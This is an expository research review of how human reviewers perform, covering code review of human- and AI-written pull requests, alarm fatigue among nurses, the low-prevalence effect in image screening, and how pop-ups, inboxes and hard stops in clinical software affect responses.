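Rahman and colleagues also found that the rate was lowest, at 35%, in pull requests with ten files, and around 60% in those with two or three files and those with more than 20. These results don't support the idea that the smallest changes are the safest, but the measure is too weak to show that ten files is an ideal size. The effect of size on coverage is clearer. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 9%.

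### A longer process for the same result

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found little sign that adding reviewers or a second round of review catches more defects, though teams sometimes accept delay because they expect it to. Over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, a team building a compiler put its code through 88 inspections, each covering about 300 lines on average. The researchers randomly assigned each inspection one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. In some two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

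In a randomized experiment by Porter and colleagues, four reviewers found no more defects than two, but a lone reviewer found fewer. Two teams of two found no more than one team of four. The experiment measured success by defects found per line, as SmartBear did. Random assignment makes that measure much more reliable, because no arrangement should consistently get cleaner code than the others.

Delay varied far more. The median time from the request to the inspection meeting was about 10 working days for most arrangements, but 20 for two teams of two reviewers with repairs in between. The researchers stopped using that arrangement after four inspections because it took so long. Those four did no better than other inspections from the same period. They found more defects than inspections with two teams and no repairs, but they took place early in the project, when all inspections were finding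 more.

With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared procedures rather than testing delay itself, which would have required showing some reviewers the same code sooner than others. The slowest procedure had no demonstrable advantage to justify taking ten days longer.

In their follow-up analysis of the same 88 inspections, Porter and colleagues found that the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and whether two particular reviewers were present explained about half of the variation in defects found. The number of reviewers and teams explained much less. A manager who wants more defects caught may do better by finding out who is good at catching them than by adding another round of inspection.

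Only 18% of the issues that teams recorded in the experiment were faults in how the program worked. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a similar figure from Microsoft, where 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Porter and colleagues counted only the faults as defects, while SmartBear, according to the blog post, counted any code change that would not have happened without the review. SmartBear's defect density figures may therefore largely reflect how often reviewers asked for tidier code.

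### When AI writes the code

Coding agents have made reviewers' time scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company had roughly reached that goal by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The extra pull requests were also larger than earlier ones.

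Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the rates at which developers reversed or fixed merged changes stayed flat. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether hurried review lets more defects through. But over the same period, automated reviewers grew to cover more pull requests than people did, so they may have caught defects that people no longer looked for. Counting fixes and reversals also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

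In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

Open-source projects tend to merge agents' pull requests sooner than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a shorter median time to merge in every month it examined. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but the difference was negligible by the usual statistical standard. It suggests that agents' changes may merge faster because they are narrower and easier to check.

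Many changes written with AI agents get no visible human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests written by a person and an AI agent together without explicit review, possibly because these tended to be easy jobs. Reviewers seem to choose what to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes did.

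However, four of the five agents in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* drew more comments on average than human authors did. A lack of comments also doesn't prove that reviewers didn't check the code. When *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they took, writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Some reviewers may be spending that time checking the code instead.

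*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, for every agent studied. As with whole plans, reviewers may look harder at larger changes, or there may be more in them to object to.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closest to measuring the defects that escape review. They tracked merged pull requests for 30 days to see whether a later pull request fixed a problem they had introduced, using human annotators and an AI judge to confirm each case. Of the changes merged, 3.7% of agents' needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from the first half of 2025, so the agents were much weaker than current ones.

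The gap doesn't reveal whether reviewers did a worse job on agents' code, because the share of changes that go in with a defect depends on both prevalence and the catch rate:

share with an escaped defect = prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 5% of human-written changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, so 2.5% of human-written changes are faulty and get through. Suppose the figure for agent-written changes is 4%. This could be because 8% of the agents' changes are faulty and reviewers still catch half, in which case the agents need to improve. It could also be because 5% are faulty, the same as for people, but reviewers catch only 20% of them, in which case review needs to improve.

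Review records were of little use in predicting which of the agents' changes would need fixing. Review time and the number of comments hardly differed between the changes that needed fixing and those that didn't. The number of commits, the separate saved steps that make up a pull request, was a better predictor. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

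## What happens when almost every alert is harmless?

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and most crossings are brief or harmless. During a study on one children's ward, 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, required anyone to act. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, 87% of which stopped within 30 seconds.

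Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often after many alerts that turn out not to matter. It is called alert fatigue when the signal is a message on a screen. In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributor to serious alarm-related incidents. People can stop responding for quite different reasons.

One possible result is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence, as when they stop hearing a ticking clock. Reviewers' responses should weaken as harmless alerts repeat, including their responses to dangerous alerts that look or sound similar. Their responses should recover after a break or a change in the alerts' appearance.

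Another possible explanation is overload, where people have more work and alerts than they have time to handle. If so, their responses should improve as soon as the load drops.

People may also reasonably infer that the next alert is probably false because nearly all the earlier ones were. If so, they would probably still respond promptly to the kinds of alert that usually prove true, and respond faster to a patient's next alarm after that patient has had a real emergency.

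Each explanation suggests a different remedy: changing how alerts look, reducing the workload, or making alerts more accurate.

### Two video studies of nurses

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They timed how long 36 nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted how many non-actionable alarms (those that didn't call for treatment or consultation) the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

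| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: half of alarms answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The observed response times on the ward don't show the steady slowing that the modelled times suggest. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the next ones about as quickly as usual and left a quarter for nearly an hour. A general slowdown should have delayed every response, so the nurses may have been choosing which alarms to leave, although this group contains only 58 alarms, probably from few children. A "response" also meant any time the nurse entered the room or looked in, so some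 of the longest times may come from nurses who ignored the alarm and came by later for another reason.

The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Bonafide and colleagues therefore ran a larger one on a ward at the same hospital, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time, non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Several other things did:

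| Circumstance | Adjusted response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min without one |
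| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Response time also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, enough to more than double it over six hours.

The second study is better evidence on the effect of recent alarms because it was larger and adjusted for other influences. In the first, something else that accompanies frequent alarms could have slowed nurses' responses. For example, children might set off more false alarms while relatives are holding them, and nurses might hurry less when a relative is there. Alarms and slow responses would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Different alarm rates are a less likely explanation for the studies' different results, since alarms sounded about 24 times an hour in the first and 21 in the second.

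The 2017 result doesn't rule out habituation, because it compares responses only after more or fewer alarms within two hours. A nurse who has heard thousands of alarms may respond no differently after another 50. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers concluded chronic exposure may matter more than short-term exposure. New nurses' faster responses fit that idea, but experienced nurses may also be slower because they have learned which alarms can wait.

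Much of the evidence suggests that nurses infer which alarms matter. They answered lethal rhythm alarms almost nine times as fast as others, and they responded faster to patients who had already had a real problem, as the researchers had predicted in 2015. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the average response to an actionable alarm took less than a minute, and concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered.

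That conclusion relies on at most 50 alarms, and an average can hide one disastrous delay. It may also be partly circular, because the 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. A nurse who arrives quickly may treat a problem that would have passed by itself ten minutes later, and the alarm would then count as actionable.

The effects of staffing and shift length suggest that overload matters too, although a nurse with a single patient may simply be closer to the room. These nurses responded more slowly as a shift went on, while the Swedish telephone nurses' urgency ratings stayed the same. Both results can be right, because getting up to check on a child takes more physical effort than choosing a rating.

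Nurses' own accounts support more than one explanation for unanswered alarms. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) observed nurses at work and found that those who didn't respond to an alarm had a reason. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and described exhaustion, indifference to repeated alarms, and deaths after staff ignored alarms or switched them off. In one survey it cites, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Nurses could give that answer because they no longer notice alarms or because they judge, usually correctly, that the alarms are false.

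### Reminders and drug warnings

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City to test whether habituation or overload better explains why clinicians ignore alerts. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which left little room to measure further decline.

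Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder, of any kind, per patient visit. The effect of repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year, was measured separately. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance.

Either failing attention or limited time could produce a 30% drop. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit, which is nearly the same number. The clinician may have time to act on only about one reminder every two visits, however many appear.

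Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders at about the same rate as others, so total workload made no difference. This compares different clinicians, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same clinician received more reminders. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit actually accepted more reminders, which Ancker and colleagues suspect reflects an unmeasured difference between patients.

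Repeated reminders may get less attention because clinicians have already considered them. When clinicians rejected a reminder the first time, they rejected 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who has good reason not to vaccinate a patient in March will probably have the same reason in June. Nobody checked whether the rejections were medically correct, so the study can't show how many useful reminders clinicians missed.

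To look for habituation directly, the researchers followed six new reminders from launch. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more of them had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to exclude a gradual decline. Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That decline could be habituation, or the doctors could have learned that few of their patients were suitable. (Whether pop-ups hold attention better than passive displays, and whether people tire of an AI agent's permission prompts, are questions for later sections.)

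### Rare targets are easier to miss

A nurse who hears an alarm knows where to look, but a baggage screener or radiologist has to search an image for something that usually isn't there. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues showed this by asking untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. WBUR (2011) gives an example based on these experiments. When 20 of 40 bags contain a weapon, a typical searcher misses about four of the 20. When the same 20 bags are mixed into a pile of 1,000 (2% prevalence), the searcher misses eight or nine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

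Low prevalence affects experts too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and also inserted the same 100 into a hospital's normal workflow over many months. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when the set was read on its own and 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests from this result that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. That is a high-end estimate, because the clinic differs from a research session in other ways, including interruptions and whether radiologists know they are being tested.

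False alarms usually fall as misses rise, which points to a higher criterion (c) rather than lower discrimination (d′). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Between medium and low prevalence, the criterion moved by a very large 1.8 standard deviations, while discrimination showed no significant change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8. More than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for inclusion.

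For Evans and colleagues' radiologists, the rise from 12% missed to 30% missed lowers z(catch rate) by 0.65. If only the criterion had changed, z(false alarm rate) would have fallen by the same amount, which would take a false alarm rate of 20%, for example, to about 7%. Any smaller fall would mean that discrimination had also worsened. Wolfe describes the false alarm rate as only "somewhat lower" and criterion shifts as an important but incomplete explanation.

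Some of the remaining misses may happen because people stop looking sooner. Wolfe's theory separates how much evidence a searcher needs before reporting a target from how long they will search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking research in which people looked directly at fewer objects when targets were rare, and asking people to be more suspicious won't help with objects they never looked at.

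Caruso and colleagues also found larger criterion shifts in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. In some experiments without feedback, the shift disappeared. A nurse who answers an alarm finds out at once whether the child is all right, so nurses may learn this expectation particularly well. Radiologists get much less feedback, yet those in the hospital study still missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic.

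Readers flag fewer women later in a batch of mammograms, although cancer is about as rare at the start as at the end. The prevalence effect can explain this decline only if readers begin by expecting more cancers than they will find.

The rarity of each type of problem also matters, not just the rarity of problems overall. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so they may also have been worse at recognising them. A reviewer's catch rate for common faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would catch an unusual one.

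### How cautious should a reviewer be?

Flagging less when problems are rare isn't necessarily a mistake. In the equal-width model used for d′ and c, the cutoff that minimises the total cost of errors is:

c = [ln((1 − p) / p) − ln(k)] / d′

Here p is prevalence, k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

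| Prevalence | Catch rate and false alarm rate if a miss is no worse than a false alarm | Catch rate and false alarm rate if a miss is 50 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% and 16% | 99.8% and 83% |
| 2% | 17% and 0.2% | 84% and 16% |
| 0.5% | 5% and 0.01% | 62% and 5% |

At a prevalence of 2%, a reviewer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should let 83% of the problems through, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. Wolfe's searchers missed 40–45% at that prevalence, so they probably didn't raise their threshold for flagging that far. The reviewer in the earlier worked example, who caught 60% of harmful actions with a 4% false alarm rate at 0.5% prevalence, acted as if a miss were about 44 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could lead to a death or the loss of a company's data, that reviewer should flag far more.

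Reviewers feel the burden of false alarms every day but seldom see the harm from a miss. Researchers have found this hard to counteract. Wolfe's team tried seven changes to the search task, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only one, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. False alarms also rose, as expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets.

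### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for an agreed measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Because alert volume is the supposed cause of fatigue, measuring it doesn't show whether fatigue occurred.

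Ten of the reviews reported how often people overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Without that information, the override rate can be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. They would now override 430 of 500, or 86%, even if they considered the remaining alerts no more carefully than before.

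Comparing different kinds of alert is more informative. Ray and colleagues reason that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every kind, and that inappropriate overrides should be most common among the most relevant alerts. If people wrongly dismiss mainly one kind, they may have misjudged its importance, and explaining the danger more clearly might help more than sending fewer alerts. By this test, the nurses who reached lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes had not become less responsive to alarms in general.

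Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a "statistically significant, sustained decrease in appropriate response rates over time", relative to an earlier baseline and after controlling for other influences on how people respond. They say the definition still needs testing, partly by checking whether such declines coincide with overload, distrust or desensitisation.

The definition is rightly based on whether responses were appropriate, but it would miss people who were already ignoring alerts when measurement began. It also requires a lot of data when real problems are rare. Researchers would need about 200 actionable alarms in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share that received an appropriate response. The 2017 study recorded one actionable alarm every 11 hours, so the two periods together would require about 4,400 hours of video,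 eight times as much as the study collected.

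## Does it matter whether a request interrupts the reviewer or waits in a list?

A ward alarm interrupts the nurse, while a silent on-screen warning waits until somebody looks at it. Most direct comparisons between notification channels come from electronic health records, where software flags a possible problem and a clinician decides what to do about it. The channels differ in how easy they are to overlook and in what happens if the clinician does nothing.

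| Channel | How the request arrives | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive icon | Appears on a screen the reviewer may have open | Work continues, perhaps without the reviewer noticing the icon |
| Inbox | Waits until the reviewer opens the list | The request gets older and may expire |
| Phone call or message | Rings or buzzes wherever the reviewer is | A caller knows that nobody answered, but a message may go unread |
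| Dismissible pop-up | Covers the screen during another task | The task stops until the reviewer clicks, but one click is enough |
| Hard stop | Blocks the action itself | The action doesn't happen |

### A pop-up compared with an icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared a pop-up with an icon at neurology clinics in Tennessee. A statistical model flagged the 596 of 7,732 clinic encounters in which the patient's predicted risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2%. In about half of these, chosen at random, the clinician saw a pop-up as well as an icon in the patient's summary panel. In the rest, the clinician saw only the icon, which opened the same pop-up when the mouse moved over it.

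| | Pop-up and icon (289 encounters) | Icon only (307 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Share of those choosing to screen who documented it | 52% | 92% |

Clinicians chose to screen about 11 times as often with the pop-up as with the icon. (The paper's "18-fold" figure is an odds ratio.) Documented assessments were only six times as common, because nearly half of the clinicians who chose to screen from the pop-up left no record of an assessment. Some may have talked to the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked only to dismiss the pop-up. Clinicians who opened the icon had probably already decided to act. There were only 12 of them, so the 92% is a rough figure.

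In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable encounters. An icon is unlikely to have halved that rate. The trial's documentation figures may leave out clinicians who assessed a patient without using the alert, since the counts are the same (63 and 11 assessments) whether the denominator is all encounters or only those where the clinician chose to screen.

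The trial measured how often clinicians responded, not how often they were right. A catch rate can't be calculated without patients who were really in danger, and the records showed no suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after the visit. If clinicians had picked patients at random, the catch rate and false alarm rate would both have been 42% with the pop-up and 4% with the icon. Discrimination (d′) would then be zero for both, and the pop-up would only have made clinicians more willing to act.

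The model's predictions also look doubtful. Its average estimate, just over 3%, implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed attempts treated at other hospitals.

Icons often fail because people don't see them. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, watched 12 clinicians use a pop-up and a passive version of a heart failure alert, and seven did not quickly notice the passive one. Clinicians found the pop-up easy to notice but annoying, and one admitted dismissing such alerts almost without reading them.

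A much larger trial tested passive reminders in cases where every patient had a real problem, an overdue follow-up after an abnormal cancer screening result. *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 44 primary care practices, with 11,980 of these patients, to different kinds of reminder or usual care. With only a reminder in the patient's record, 22.7% of patients completed the recommended follow-up within 120 days, compared with 22.9% under usual care. When staff also sent the patient a letter and then phoned, 31.0% did. The letter and call were harder to overlook, but they also went directly to the patient, who had a stronger reason to act.

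### A pop-up compared with an inbox

The BETTER CARE-HF trial compared a pop-up with an inbox message that covered several patients at once. It concerned a class of heart failure drugs called MRAs, which doctors often fail to prescribe to patients who would benefit. According to NYU Langone's *BETTER CARE-Heart Failure* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 180 cardiologists to one of three groups:

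| Group | Eligible patients | Patients newly prescribed the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up during the patient's visit | 755 | 29.6% |
| Inbox message about several patients | 812 | 15.6% |
| Usual care | 644 | 11.7% |

The inbox message helped a little and the pop-up helped much more, but the two differed in timing and grouping as well as channel. The pop-up appeared while the doctor was seeing the patient. The messages came monthly and doctors usually read them between visits, so acting on one meant returning to a patient who had already gone home. The trial therefore can't show how much of the pop-up's advantage came from interrupting the doctor.

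The American College of Cardiology's *Visit Volume and Effectiveness of Electronic Tools to Improve HF Care* (2023) reports that the pop-up increased prescribing most among cardiologists who saw many patients.

A pop-up can also work because it makes the recommended action easy. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a pop-up used at clinics around Detroit. It appeared when a clinician signed a bacterial sinusitis prescription for the wrong antibiotic or for more than five days, and it offered the preferred prescription already filled in. The share of patients who received optimal treatment rose from 7% in the spring and summer of 2024 to 30% in the same months of 2025. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond to the pop-up.

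This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something other than the alert could have improved prescribing. Use of other sinusitis treatments, such as nasal sprays, hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in care less likely. The alert addressed only the choice of antibiotic and the length of treatment, so a clinician could follow it and still prescribe a drug the patient didn't need. Boettcher and colleagues note that most people diagnosed with acute sinusitis don't need an antibiotic, and the study did not check whether these patients did.

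Two alerts in the same channel can also perform very differently. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021) compared a commercial alert with one built on good design practice. Both were dismissible and recommended beta-blockers, another type of heart drug. Clinicians engaged with 62% of the better-designed alerts and 28% of the commercial ones, and prescribed the drug after 14% of the better-designed alerts and none of the commercial ones. A poorly designed pop-up could therefore do worse than a good inbox message.

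### Requests left in an inbox

Clinicians sometimes leave inbox messages unopened, and sometimes open them but fail to act. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays at a Veterans Affairs medical centre in Houston and its satellite clinics. After two weeks, 18.1% of the alerts were unopened. After four weeks, clinicians had taken no follow-up action on 92 of the 1,196 alerts (7.7%).

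Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that did not receive timely follow-up. The share without timely follow-up was 7.3% for opened alerts and 9.7% for unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians sometimes learned of a result without opening the alert, for example by reading the patient's record during a visit. Opened alerts disappeared from the list, so a clinician who read one and then got distracted had no reminder. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping each alert on the screen until the clinician signs it and states what they have done.

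These were serious omissions. Of the 92 results, 26 led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers.

Sending the alert to two people didn't help. The system did this when someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the test. Clinicians left 24% of these alerts unopened, compared with 12% of those sent to one person, and the adjusted odds of no timely follow-up were twice as high. When the researchers phoned about neglected results, seven clinicians volunteered that following up was somebody else's job. Tests ordered by a stand-in or a specialist may be harder to follow up anyway, so the second recipient may not have caused all the difference.

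When a radiologist also spoke to a clinician by phone, 1.5% of results lacked timely follow-up, compared with 11.3% when the alert was the only communication and the patient wasn't admitted to hospital. But radiologists probably called only about emergencies, which clinicians would have handled faster anyway.

Later studies rely mostly on clinicians' memories. In a survey by Singh and colleagues, 29.8% of primary care physicians said they had overlooked test results, according to Dark Daily's *Electronic Health Record Systems Plagued by Issue of ‘Alert Overload’* (2013). *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026) asked 25 paediatric hospital doctors a similar question. Eleven said they had missed a result in the past year, and another 11 weren't sure. These answers can't establish a miss rate, but the unsure ones suggest that these doctors often don't find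 out what they have missed.

Clutter makes important messages harder to find. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), clinicians in focus groups reported getting many alerts unrelated to abnormal results, many of which they considered unnecessary.

A message that waits in an inbox can be read too late, even if someone reads it the same day. In *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center* (2025), staff received alerts about pupils' questionnaire answers by email, outside the clinic's main record system. They usually read them at the end of the day, after the pupils had left, so they could still catch a problem but could no longer raise it during the visit.

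### A stop that clinicians could not dismiss

If alerts are too easy to dismiss, a hospital can block the action instead. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published by Strom's team in 2010, that tested this approach. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes warfarin much more likely to cause bleeding.

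The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the intervention group, a pop-up blocked any order that would combine the drugs. Clinicians could get past it only by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

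Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 hard stops, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes. In the control group, they gave up 13.5% of 148 comparable orders. A pharmacist's call that came more than ten minutes later could not raise the control group's percentage, so the comparison probably overstates the hard stop's advantage. The hard stop's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

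The trial's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert. It later ended the trial early because four patients in the intervention group got a drug late or went without it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, needed it as a preventive treatment and did not receive it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

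Needed treatment was delayed or omitted for four of the 52 patients involved in the hard stops, or about 8%. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Nobody counted how many cases of bleeding the hard stop prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. The trial's main measure also treated every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug, so some of the four harmful delays may have counted as successes.

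Harm of this kind seems uncommon in published studies, although few may have looked for it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, most of which tested interruptive alerts, and almost all reported better prescribing. Besides Strom's trial, the review mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, such as when a pregnant woman is prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

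### What interruptions cost

Each interruptive alert takes little time. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a health system whose hospital staff received 53,106 such alerts a month, which took up about 71 hours in total, or roughly five seconds each.

Those seconds don't include the effort of returning to the original task or any mistakes made in it. In the mammography studies, radiologists who read amid interruptions recalled more women without finding significantly more cancers. Frequent pop-ups can also make people respond less to later ones, as with alarm fatigue.

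In the trials, the benefit per interruption was fairly high. Walsh and colleagues' pop-up produced about one more documented assessment than the icon for every five or six times it appeared. In the heart failure trial, one extra patient received the drug for every six who triggered the pop-up. Both systems interrupted clinicians only about patients software had already selected. Showing Walsh and colleagues' pop-up at all 7,732 encounters, rather than only the 596 flagged ones, would have interrupted clinicians 13 times as often, mostly about patients the model considered low-risk.

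The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at a Boston hospital accepted a hard stop for a serious danger but preferred quieter flags for minor matters. They said they were more likely to click through an alert without much thought when it interrupted urgent work. Some wanted non-urgent alerts in a batch that they could clear when they had a spare minute. Only 15 of the more than 400 clinicians invited took part, so people with strong feelings about alerts may be overrepresented.

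Experiments outside medicine suggest that batching email and notifications makes people feel better. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress*, had 124 adults limit themselves to checking email three times a day for one week and check it freely for another. Participants reported less stress in the restricted week. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received three batches a day felt more attentive and productive, while those who received no notifications felt more anxious.

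Both experiments relied on self-reported stress, mood and attention. Neither tested whether people found an important message among the others in time, so they don't show how batching affects the catch rate. The heart failure trial comes closer because it measured what doctors did. Its batched messages led to about half as many prescriptions per eligible patient as its pop-ups.

Some clinicians in Blecker and colleagues' study suggested combining the channels. The alert would wait in a sidebar and become a pop-up only if nobody had dealt with it by, for example, the end of the day. This would spare clinicians many interruptions, but it would suit only problems that can safely wait that long.

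## What do long queues and deadlines do to reviewers' decisions?

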